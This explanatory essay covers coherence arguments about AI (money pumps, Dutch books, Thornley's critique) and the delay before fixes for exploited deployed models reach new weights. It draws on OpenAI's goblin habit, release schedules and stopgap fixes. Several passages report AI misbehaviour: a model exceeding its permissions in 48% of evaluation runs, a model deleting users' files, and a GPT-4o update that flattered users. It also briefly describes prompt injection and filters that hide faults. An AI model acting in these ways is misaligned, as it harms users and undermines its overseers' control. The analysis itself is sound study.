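# Retraining, successor models and the delay between exploitation and penalty

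## Why being exploited might make an AI system more coherent

In decision theory, an agent is coherent if its preferences or probabilities fit together so that no series of trades or bets is certain to leave it worse off. Some writers on AI safety expect capable AI systems to become coherent. They argue that an incoherent system keeps losing things it values to anyone who spots the inconsistency, and that whatever process shapes the system will eventually remove the behaviour that causes these losses. They have usually used this argument to support the prediction that advanced AI will pursue goals consistently and be hard to stop.

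Exploitation can make an AI system more coherent only if some process connects the loss to a change in the system, and for the language models now in commercial use that process is indirect. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and then deploys it, usually with the weights fixed. If someone exploits the deployed model, gaining from its inconsistency or pliability at the expense of its goals or of the person it works for, any correction to the weights has to wait for later training, and the corrected model is often a successor.

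### A money pump in numbers

The standard illustration of incoherence is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for any swap to something it prefers. It begins with C and 10 units. A trader offers B for C plus 1 unit, and the agent accepts, leaving it with B and 9 units. The trader then offers A for B plus 1 unit, and the agent accepts again, leaving it with A and 8 units. Since it prefers C to A, it pays another unit to get C back. It now has C again, but 7 units instead of 10. Two more rounds leave it with 1 unit, which it spends on a final swap for B.

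The agent wanted each of those trades individually, and bad luck played no part. But the example assumes that there is a trader, that the agent values money as well as A, B and C, that its preferences stay the same from one trade to the next, and that it neither remembers the last cycle nor looks ahead to the next.

Bets on probabilities work the same way, and a set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Suppose a forecasting procedure values a contract at one price today but expects, on average, to value it at another after seeing new evidence. A bettor can then offer it a sequence of contracts that it considers fair when offered but that add up to a certain loss. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that the most a bettor can extract, as a share of the procedure's starting wealth, is D/(1 + D), where D is the largest difference between the probabilities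 that the two predictive distributions assign to any one event. If D is 0.25, the bettor can extract up to a fifth of the wealth. The result concerns only whether the two distributions agree, so either may still be accurate. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found substantial incoherence in language models' probability forecasts.

### What follows from the pump, and what does not

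Many writers have used examples like these to draw the much stronger conclusion that an agent nobody can exploit must maximise expected utility. Such an agent acts as if it gave every outcome a number, weighted each number by the outcome's probability, and chose the action with the highest total. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems usually cited for this conclusion and found that none supports it.

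The best known of these theorems is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Levine (2026) explains for mathematicians new to the field in *Math for AI safety*. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions on outcomes, and it has four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). Its preferences contain no cycles (transitivity). They do not reverse abruptly when probabilities change a little (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged (independence). If all four hold, some utility function represents the agent's choices. Neither the axioms nor the conclusion involves trades, losses or exploiters, and Thornley makes the same point about the theorems of Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey, and Cox. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain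 an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative in one respect and better in none. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences, which are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, responded in the comments with a theorem about an agent that names a price for moving from any possible world to any other. Shah showed that if no trader can lead the agent round a loop in which it pays at every step, its preferences must be transitive. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cyclic preferences, which falls well short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The two eventually agreed that an agent with complete preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximising expected utility.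 Both also doubted that an agent's preferences have to be complete. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error by leaving the completeness condition unstated.

Completeness is a substantive requirement because preferences can have gaps. Someone might prefer neither a Fabergé egg nor a lost wedding album to the other, and still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg with the dollar. A trader can try to exploit this gap by offering the person the album for the egg and the dollar, then the egg alone for the album, and keeping the dollar. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy refuses the second swap, because it ranks the egg alone below the egg with the dollar.

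Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who has written a book defending money-pump arguments, objected that the agent has no reason to refuse at that point, because the egg with the dollar is no longer on offer and nothing still available is better than the egg alone. Thornley replied that he was predicting how artificial agents might behave, and that they might follow the policy whether or not rationality recommends it. That reply seems sufficient for a question about what training produces, because a training signal against the loss favours any habit that prevents it, whether or not the habit is well founded.

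An agent that has gaps in its preferences and follows Thornley's policy is coherent, in the sense that no series of trades is certain to leave it worse off, but it does not maximise expected utility. So even if exploitation and retraining work exactly as the argument requires, they need not produce the maximiser that much of the literature describes. They might instead produce a system that no longer loses in the ways somebody has noticed.

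### How a loss could change the agent

A proof that an agent can lose money does not by itself change the agent. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, describes three ways such losses could lead to more coherent agents. The agent may reform its own preferences. The processes that produce it, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may favour coherence. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

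In Grace's example, a shopping assistant buys its owner a gym membership at $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 version with morning classes, and later accepts $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes but forbids morning visits. The assistant's behaviour alone cannot rule out that it wanted exactly this sequence, so Grace argues that the internal causes of the behaviour matter. If the assistant favours both better memberships and saving money, but weighs them differently from one offer to the next, then it has a fault that somebody has a reason to repair.

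AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to make itself more coherent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the realistic chance of loss must be large enough for it to prioritize the problem. The prospect of loss must also move it towards coherence, which isn't guaranteed, since an agent that has just paid 3 units for three swaps it wanted could equally conclude that the money was well spent. Finally, it must be able to change its own preferences. A deployed language model generally fails this last condition. It may detect a bad bargain and refuse the next one in the same conversation, but its weights don't change, and a new conversation starts from the same weights.

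Competition could in principle do more to make agents coherent. The forum post *Agency and Coherence* describes a population of self-copying agents with random reflexes. Some waste effort by transforming their surroundings in circles, while those whose reflexes point the same way reach useful states more often and leave more copies. Once coherent agents are common, the pressure rises because they seek out incoherent agents and exploit them. Levine gives the same reason for expecting agents that look like maximisers even where nobody designed them that way. Both accounts assume that agents that lose out become a smaller share of the population. A commercial model that loses its owner $1 a week does not leave fewer copies for that reason alone, and whether its eventual replacement amounts to selection depends on what passes from one version to the next.

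That leaves the processes that produce the agent, which for language models are the developer's training runs. AI Impacts notes that a developer who alters a model after a loss may care only about bringing its preferences into line with their own, not about coherence as such. In Grace's example, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday and it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI is consistent, but the two of you together could have done better. A developer would correct that AI as readily as an incoherent one, so corrected losses don't by themselves show that a system is becoming more coherent.

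Nobody knows how strong any of these pressures is. Grace says that an incentive for something does not mean it will happen. She notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, though she grants that designed machines may change faster than evolved animals.

### The outer optimiser and the absent trader

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the version of the argument that bears most directly on training in a written discussion with Ngo in September 2021. He imagines an agent that pays five apples for something on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday and then trades the oranges for four apples, which leaves it back where it started but one apple short. An outer optimiser is a process that adjusts a system from outside according to how well it scores, as training adjusts a model's weights. Yudkowsky argues that,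 to the extent that the outer optimiser trains the agent out of such circuits, it makes the small parts of the agent's thinking consistent with one another, and the whole comes to resemble, imperfectly, the maximisation of a utility function. This leaves open how many such circuits training reaches.

*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking, explains the mechanism in more detail. An agent pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 more to go on to San Jose and another $50 to return to Berkeley, so it is back where it started with $150 less. Its programmers can see that the money was wasted, and object, without knowing any decision theory. A reinforcement learner whose reward depends on money will gradually learn to avoid the circuit even if nobody notices it. The page adds the caveat that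 a kind of optimisation strong enough to produce a capable agent might still leave some particular incoherence in place. A companion page, *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, supplies the other premise, that powerful agents will have undergone strong and general optimisation, by their makers or by themselves.

In a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, Michael St. Jules questioned who would run the money pumps. Many of them look contrived, and without an adversary the right sequence of offers may never come up. Financial markets might supply some, but an agent could learn to avoid exploitation in markets and keep its other preferences as they were. He added that breaking a cycle has a downside for the agent, which has to give up one of the rankings that made it. Another commenter, Lauro Langosco, replied that the usual prediction is not that advanced systems will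 be perfectly coherent, only that they will be coherent enough in practice that people cannot count on inconsistency to shut them down.

St. Jules's question has a better answer for a deployed model than for one in training. *Agency and Coherence* observes that developers mostly train models alone, on data and tasks that are not designed to find their weaknesses, so the pressure towards coherence is weaker than it would be among rivals. Natural circuits like the apples and oranges will still occur and cause some loss. A deployed model, by contrast, deals with customers, sellers and, as Levine notes, increasingly other AI agents, any of which may gain from finding the loop. Those with a motive to run the pump therefore tend to arrive after the outer optimiser has stopped running.

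### Losses in deployment, penalties in training

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. Post-training then uses further examples and reinforcement learning to teach the model to follow instructions, show a certain character and solve problems with checkable answers. After post-training, the developer deploys the model.

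Pretraining alone can leave a model exploitable even when it succeeds completely. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes a model that predicts the training text perfectly and assigns a claim a higher probability in one language or format than in another. The two probabilities are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ measures how far the setting shifts the model's answer. With ρ at 0.2, these are 0.60 and 0.40. A bettor can sell the model a contract on the claim at 0.60 in the first format, buy it back at 0.40 in the second, and keep 0.20 whether the claim is true or false. The format may have indicated who wrote the training text, but in deployment the person asking chooses it, so it carries no evidence about the claim. Further training on the same objective would not close the gap, because the model already does as well on that objective as any model can.

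Reinforcement learning can close such gaps, provided that the reward counts what the model lost. In its simplest form the change to the weights after an action is

Δw = η · R · ∇ log p(action),

where p(action) is the probability the model gave to what it did, the gradient ∇ is the direction in weight space that would raise that probability, η is a small step size, and R is the reward measured against an average, so that a poor result is negative. Put Grace's shopping assistant in a simulated gym sale and let R fall with every wasted dollar. When it accepts the bad deal R is negative, and the update makes the same choice less likely next time. Loss and penalty arrive almost together here, and they fall on the same model. Yudkowsky's argument fits this case best. If R records only whether the owner ended up with a gym membership, the dollar vanishes from the calculation and the habit stays.

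In deployment, exploitation can cause a loss without a penalty. A loss is the harm exploitation does to the model's owner or the model's goals, while a penalty is a training signal that makes the exploited behaviour less likely. If a thousand customers use the assistant and each overpays by $1 a week, together they lose $1,000 a week, but the weights stay as they were on release day because nobody is computing updates to them. The next customer gets an assistant that is just as easy to exploit. A penalty can also occur without any real-world loss, as when a developer stages the gym sale in training before a customer encounters it.

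A loss in service becomes a penalty only if people feed it back into development. Levine describes five stages of building an AI system: developers define the behaviour they want, choose how to measure it, train the system, test it and deploy it. Failures in use then send them back to an earlier stage. It is not always clear which one. Perhaps the assistant overpaid because nobody specified that it should compare new offers with earlier ones, because the measure of success ignored price, or because the training examples contained no sequences of offers. Or the tests might have been too similar to the training examples to expose the fault. Somebody has to notice the loss, trace it to a cause and build a training signal that addresses that cause. The developer then has to train with that signal and release the result.

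Retraining or replacing an exploited model takes time, and the model usually stays in service and keeps losing in the meantime. Its successor may be a further-trained version of the same model or a new model, trained from scratch, that never made the bad trade. How late does the penalty arrive, and if a different model receives it, does that matter for the claim that exploitation makes AI systems coherent?

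## How long a fix takes to reach a model's weights

The lag is the time between an exploitation in deployment and the first release of a model trained against it. For a large commercial model, it can be seven or eight months, only part of which is training.

### The stages of the lag

Suppose a gym's sales staff discover that an AI shopping assistant will accept a repeating cycle of upgrades and discounts, paying a little each time. Once the developer has noticed the losses and diagnosed their cause, it has to wait for a training run that can still include the correction. It then trains, tests and releases the new model. Some of the developer's customers switch within a day, and others only when the old model shuts down.

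Migration falls outside the lag, because by then the corrected weights exist and customers can choose them. So

lag = noticing + diagnosis + waiting + training and testing + release.

A correction has to wait because a developer can't always add it to a model right away. Late in a training run, changing the data or the rewards may mean redoing work, and close to release it also means repeating the tests. At some point the run reaches a cutoff, after which the developer no longer accepts that change. If cutoffs come every T days, and a correction is equally likely to be ready on any day between two of them, it waits between 0 and T days, or T/2 on average.

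Suppose the developer takes 30 days to notice the gym's trick and another 60 to diagnose it. Training runs close every 60 days, so the correction waits 30 days on average for the next closing date, and each model comes out 90 days after its run closes. The average lag is then 30 + 60 + 30 + 90 = 210 days. It would be 180 days if the correction were ready just before a run closed, and 240 if it just missed the closing date. If the assistant's customers lose $1,000 a week, they would lose $30,000 over the 210 days.

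The same numbers imply that the developer will keep releasing models with the fault after its engineers have the correction. A run closes every 60 days and its model is released 90 days later, so an average of 90/60 = 1.5 models from closed runs are awaiting release at any moment. The gym's customers will see one or two new models fail in the old way, and might reasonably conclude that the developer has done nothing.

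Uneven closing dates make the average wait longer. If the intervals alternate between 30 and 90 days, they still average 60, but a correction is three times as likely to become ready during a long interval as during a short one. The average wait is then (¼ × 15) + (¾ × 45) = 37.5 days instead of 30. In general, the average wait is the average of T² divided by twice the average of T, where T is the length of an interval.

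Halving T from 60 days to 30 takes only 15 days off the average lag, while halving the time for diagnosis takes off 30. A developer that retrained every few hours but changed nothing else would still have an average lag of 180 days, down from 210.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains, with dates, why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Nobody gained from this unwanted habit, so it was not an exploitation, but it went through most of these stages. OpenAI had to notice the habit, find its cause and wait for a model that it could train differently.

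OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. No test had failed, but users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These are relative increases, so both words may still have been rare. OpenAI was not especially alarmed, and it noticed the words again only a few months later.

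The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked for a cause. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and the instructions for "Nerdy" told the model to be a playful, unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of the traffic. According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881%, or roughly fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

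The Nerdy instructions could explain some playfulness, but not why mentions of goblins increased from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. One reward stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had designed it to encourage the Nerdy style. In the update rule for reinforcement learning, R was a little larger when a goblin appeared, so training kept making goblins more likely.

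OpenAI applied that reward only to answers in the Nerdy style. But as mentions of goblins became more common under the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. Reinforcement learning changes weights that the model uses in every conversation, so a habit may not stay in the setting where it was rewarded.

The goblins also spread through the reuse of model outputs. OpenAI uses some of the answers that a model produces during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Once the reward had made goblins more frequent, more of these examples contained them, and a model trained on the examples became more likely to produce goblins itself. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls,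 ogres and pigeons. Removing the reward would not have been enough, because a new model could still learn the habit from the examples.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026), a software vendor's changelog, dates the release of GPT-5.5 to 23 April, more than five weeks after OpenAI withdrew Nerdy. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

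OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins and other creatures as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction against them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the wording from Codex's files: the model was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Arena, a site where people compare models, did not use the instruction in its own setup. Its plot of creature words across GPT models, described in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, supports OpenAI's account with evidence from outside the company.

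### Which release had the correction

OpenAI did not name the first model with the correction in its weights, either in its April account or when it launched GPT-5.6. The most likely candidate is GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 was still OpenAI's latest flagship on 22 June, according to eWeek's *GPT-5.6 Rumors* (2026). OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June and released it generally on 9 July.

The only public hint that GPT-5.6 had fewer goblins is a joking complaint from Tejal Patwardhan of OpenAI that people weren't discussing "goblinbench" enough. She gave no score. In *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed her remark among the model's dramatic improvements.

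An earlier model could also have received the correction. OpenAI keeps changing its models after launch, so its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares the new models with recent versions of older ones, whose results may differ from those at launch. OpenAI may have removed the goblins from GPT-5.5 in an unannounced revision. It may have done the same with GPT-5.5 Instant, which ChatGPT used for everyday conversations until August.

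GPT-5.6 could include a fix even though its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or no information, came a month before OpenAI withdrew Nerdy. *The new GPT-5.6 family* (Willison, 2026) gives the cutoff as 16 February 2026. The faulty reward and the fine-tuning examples both belong to post-training, so OpenAI could have changed them after it had settled the pretraining data.

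If GPT-5.6 was the first corrected release, OpenAI took 221 to 250 days to get from the first clear sighting to general release, depending on which day in November the sighting occurred. It noticed the habit within weeks, then took about four months to trace the cause, including a period when it did not think the matter urgent. Waiting, training, testing and release took the remaining 116 days or so. The invented example allowed a similar 120 days for those stages, but only 60 for diagnosis.

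The habit may have started earlier. The blogger Ace Linguist (2026) searched her own ChatGPT history and found "goblin" in a conversation from 27 March 2025, probably with GPT-4o. Counting from that day would make the period more than 15 months. One person's history is weak evidence, and the conversation would not load, but OpenAI also says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1.

Fixing an exploited weakness could take longer than the goblin fix. OpenAI could search billions of words for "goblin", but a bad bargain may look like any other purchase, and the person who profits from it has no reason to report it. The fix could also come sooner, because OpenAI would probably have taken the first warning more seriously if the goblins had been costing customers money.

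With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also moved a different correction into the weights. It had deployed earlier models with extra prompts telling them to be careful not to overwrite users' work, and it trained GPT-5.6 to do this without the prompts. On OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding overwrites and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 0.83. On a stricter measure that also required the model to finish the task correctly, both scored 0.44. The trained correction worked about as well as the prompts, but no better, and thezvi collected complaints from users whose files Sol had deleted.

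### A good result that may not be a correction

The first release to behave well after an incident may not be the first that its developer trained against the incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that drew on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The evaluation tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in service, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

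A model released soon after an incident may not have a fix for it in its weights, because its training may have ended earlier. Willison (2026) listed accidental cyberattacks by OpenAI and Anthropic models under test among the topics of his July newsletter, and Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026) reported the new model's release on 3 September. But the Chinese technology writer 梦晨 (2026) reported in *奥特曼：GPT-6早训练完了，更更更强的模型很快发布* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Astra had finished training long before it came out.

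Astra's better behaviour may therefore come from alignment work that OpenAI did before the incident and for other reasons, even though OpenAI built the evaluation in response to the incident. To measure the lag properly, an outsider would need to know when the developer changed the training and whether the model was still in training at that point. Developers seldom publish either.

### From closing date to release

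The time between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release gives a rough idea of how long the last stages take. GPT-5.5 had a cutoff of 1 December 2025 and came out on 23 April 2026. GPT-5.6 had a cutoff of 16 February and came out on 9 July. Both intervals are 143 days. OpenAI may have kept preparing the pretraining data after each cutoff, so the time from finalizing that data to release was probably shorter. Post-training ends later still, which is how a change made in March could reach a release in July.

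Testing takes up part of this time. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and strengthening it against attacks before the preview, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). General release followed 13 days after the preview began. Some outsiders had access for much longer. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) quotes Pietro Schirano, head of the software company MagicPath AI, who had been testing the model "for months". He may have used early versions while OpenAI was still training later ones, so testing and training periods can overlap and shouldn't simply be added together.

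Computing power does not seem to limit the speed of testing. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), mentions about 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks on the model and its safeguards, which ten thousand GPUs could complete in about three days. People need longer than that to interpret the results, fix the problems they find and test the fixes.

OpenAI also tried to predict how the new model would behave once deployed. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer for each, and used software to label the answers. From the labels, it estimated, for example, that 8.6 per 100,000 of Sol's turns would break the company's harassment policy. To check the method, it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with that model's actual behavior. The median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors mostly in the rarer categories.

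This kind of simulation could show before release whether a correction for goblins had worked, because a goblin appears in a single answer. It would be less useful for testing a correction for money pumps, because OpenAI replaced only the last answer in each conversation. A pump takes several trades, and the trader's next offer depends on what the model has just accepted. To test for pumps, a developer would need a simulated trader that responds to the new model.

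### How often new models come out

T is easiest to estimate from release dates, which are public, although they are only a proxy for the dates on which training runs close. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date on which the company might retire each Claude model. For older models with a date in their names, this is normally one year after that date. For example, an earlier version of the page gave 5 August 2026 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Opus 4.1, whose name contains the date 5 August 2025. Subtracting a year from the earliest retirement dates of newer models therefore gives their approximate launch dates.

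The method can be off by a week or two. Claude Haiku 4.5 has 1 October 2025 in its name, but Anthropic promised to keep it until at least 15 October 2026. If the date in the name is when Anthropic fixed the weights, the model may have launched two weeks later. The inferred date for Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026, fits its appearance in Willison's July newsletter.

| Models | Releases in 2026 unless marked | Days between releases |
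|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.6 (5 February), 4.7 (16 April), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 July), 5.5 (22 September) | 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Claude Fable | 5 (9 June), 5.1 (1 September), 5.2 (9 November) | 84, 69 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.6 (17 February), 5 (30 June), 5.5 (28 September) | 133, 90 |
| Claude Haiku | 4.5 (15 October 2025), 5.5 (7 October) | 357 |
| OpenAI flagships | GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 77, 56 |

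The Claude dates in the table are inferred, and the OpenAI dates are those of general release or, for Astra, the start of its rollout. Opus models came out 57 days apart on average. If training runs close at the same intervals, the average wait for a correction to Opus is between 29 and 30 days, allowing for the uneven gaps. For Haiku, the smallest and cheapest line, it would be about 179 days. A business that uses Haiku for thousands of routine requests could therefore still be using a model with a known weakness months after Opus customers had a corrected one.

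The intervals between OpenAI's flagships look similar, but the company also releases other models and updates. On 6 August, four weeks after GPT-5.6 became generally available, it released new versions of its models under the same names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two sets as the July and August versions. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with two cheaper models in the same month, according to its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026), published on 2 October, already directed readers to GPT-6.1 Sol.

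### New releases and new pretraining runs

Few of these releases can have been pretrained from scratch. Pretraining a frontier model is a large undertaking, and a developer can release several models from one pretrained base by repeating or extending the post-training. GPT-6.1 Sol appeared within weeks of GPT-6 Sol, which leaves little time for a new pretraining run. A later knowledge cutoff doesn't show that a model was pretrained from scratch. GPT-5.6's cutoff was 77 days later than GPT-5.5's, so OpenAI had added newer text, but it could have done that by continuing to pretrain an existing base.

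T depends on where the fault has to be corrected. OpenAI could remove the goblin reward and filter the examples in time for the next round of post-training. A model that gives a claim different probabilities in different formats may have learned to do so in pretraining. Its developer could try to suppress the difference in post-training, or change the pretraining and wait for the next run. If new pretraining runs closed every 180 days (an illustrative figure) and models came out 143 days after closing, the total in the earlier example would be 30 + 60 + 90 + 143 = 323 days.

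The wait for pretraining can also grow without warning. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. This delays any correction that depends on the new run by at least as long, but need not delay corrections that Anthropic can make by further post-training an existing model.

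OpenAI's pause earlier in the year had a similarly limited effect on what customers received. 梦晨 reported that the company had stopped training future models over safety concerns, and that Astra came out because it had already finished training. A pause may therefore not affect release dates until several models later.

### Old models that stay in service

Losses can continue after a corrected release ends the lag, because customers may go on using the old model. How quickly they switch depends partly on who chooses the model. OpenAI decides which models each kind of ChatGPT user can have. Paying users could choose GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats from 9 July, while people on the free plan got a new default model only on 6 August. Even then, Codex and ChatGPT Work, the company's tool for longer professional tasks, kept the July versions of Sol and Luna. Two people using "GPT-5.6 Sol" in August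 could therefore have been using different weights, and a correction made only in the August version would have reached only one of them.

Businesses that build products on a model usually specify the exact version and decide when to change it. Anthropic gives them at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and advises them to test the replacement thoroughly in their applications well before the retirement date. The old version keeps working until then.

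In practice, models last much longer than the notice period. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says models are usually deprecated around a year after release. Deprecation is when Anthropic stops recommending a model and sets a retirement date. Claude Opus 4 stayed in service for 397 days and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 427, counting from the dates in their names. Anthropic had promised to keep them until at least 14 May and 29 September 2026, respectively, and retired them about one and two months after those dates.

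People may still be using a model after its developer retires it on its own servers. Companies that resell Claude models on their own platforms, for example, set their own retirement dates. Claude 3 Haiku lasted 774 days on Anthropic's platform, counting from the date in its name, 7 March 2024. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists the model's shutdown date there as 23 August 2026, four months after Anthropic's.

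New models come out every two months and stay in service for a year or more, so many versions run at the same time. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 18 models that it had not yet retired, six of them versions of Opus. If Opus 5.5 corrected a weakness in Opus 4.6, the older model would still be available with that weakness for at least 136 days, from September 2026 to February 2027. A customer who had tested Opus 4.6 carefully and was happy with it might see no reason to switch sooner, especially if they had never noticed the weakness.

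This overlap can cost nearly as much as the lag. In the earlier illustration, the shopping assistant's customers lost $30,000 before a corrected model came out. Suppose they then move to it at a steady rate over 52 weeks. On average, half of them still have the old assistant, so they lose an average of $500 a week, or another $26,000 in total. If the developer could move everyone on the day of release, it would prevent that second loss without having to produce the correction any faster.

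A model's retirement eventually stops the losses, even if no one has found their cause. But Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, and its published schedule depends on a model's age, not on whether people have learned to exploit it.

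## Fixes that leave the weights unchanged and losses nobody reports

A developer that needs months to retrain a model can often limit the damage within days by giving the model new instructions, restricting what it can do, checking its messages and decisions, or restoring an older version. A business that uses the model can do much of this itself. The lag continues until someone releases a model trained against the fault. A quick fix can lengthen the lag by removing the complaints that would have led the developer to retrain.

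### Quick remedies and the records they leave

In the gym's trick, sales staff lead a shopping assistant through a cycle of upgrades and discounts. The fastest remedy is a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The owner could tell the assistant to compare every offer with the membership it started from. OpenAI used a system prompt to limit GPT-5.5's goblins. A prompt works only as far as the model follows it, and it creates no training signal. It also leaves no list of blocked attempts, because when it works, the conversation looks like any other in which the assistant turned down an offer.

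Restricting the assistant's tools limits the damage from a bad decision without making the decision less likely. The owner could cap its spending, or let it change memberships only once a year. A spending cap doesn't prevent every loss, though. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, a shopkeeping agent that Anthropic lent to a newsroom could spend at most $80 per purchase, but the cap did not stop it from giving away stock it already had. Refusing a purchase doesn't change the model's weights, but the developer can train on the refusals later if the software logs them.

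A filter is separate software, often a smaller model, that blocks messages it classifies as harmful. An input filter could block the gym's offer before it reaches the assistant, and then nobody learns whether the assistant would have accepted. An output filter blocks the acceptance after the assistant has written it, which leaves better evidence because the developer has both the offer and the bad answer.

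An approval step requires the owner to confirm each deal. When the owner refuses one, the record contains the assistant's decision and a judgement that it was wrong, which is nearly a training example. Approvals are less reliable evidence, because the owner may approve a bad deal. A second, supervising model can check deals without making anyone wait, but if it has the same weights as the assistant, the same trick may work on it.

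The last resort is a rollback to an earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began the rollback on Monday (OpenAI, quoted in Willison 2025). Users began to get different weights three days after the update, but OpenAI had trained those weights before the fault appeared. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists refining the training to steer the model away from flattery as a further step, still to come. A rollback helps only when the fault is new. If the assistant learned its weakness for cyclic upgrades in pretraining, every version built on the same base may have it.

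### How a fix can hide the fault

The number of losses a developer sees depends on three quantities:

losses = attempts × acceptance rate × share of acceptances that take effect.

Only the acceptance rate describes the model, and losses can fall while that rate stays the same. Suppose gyms try the trick 1,000 times a week and the assistant accepts 40% of the time, causing 400 losses. The developer then adds an output filter that catches 95% of the acceptances, which reduces the losses to 20. If its engineers investigate only faults that cause at least 100 losses a week, this fault no longer qualifies. Some gyms then give up because the trick so rarely works. If attempts fall to 100 a week, there are 2 losses, 99.5% fewer than before the filter, although the assistant still accepts 40% of the time.

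Another business that builds on the same model without the filter gets the original fault. The first business gets the fault back if it later removes the filter to save money, perhaps because it has had no trouble for a year.

Blocked attempts can become training data, and OpenAI has done something close to this with Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or email in the hope that the agent will obey them, a technique known as prompt injection. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as saying when Atlas launched that the company had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, and had separately built guardrails and systems to detect and block attacks.

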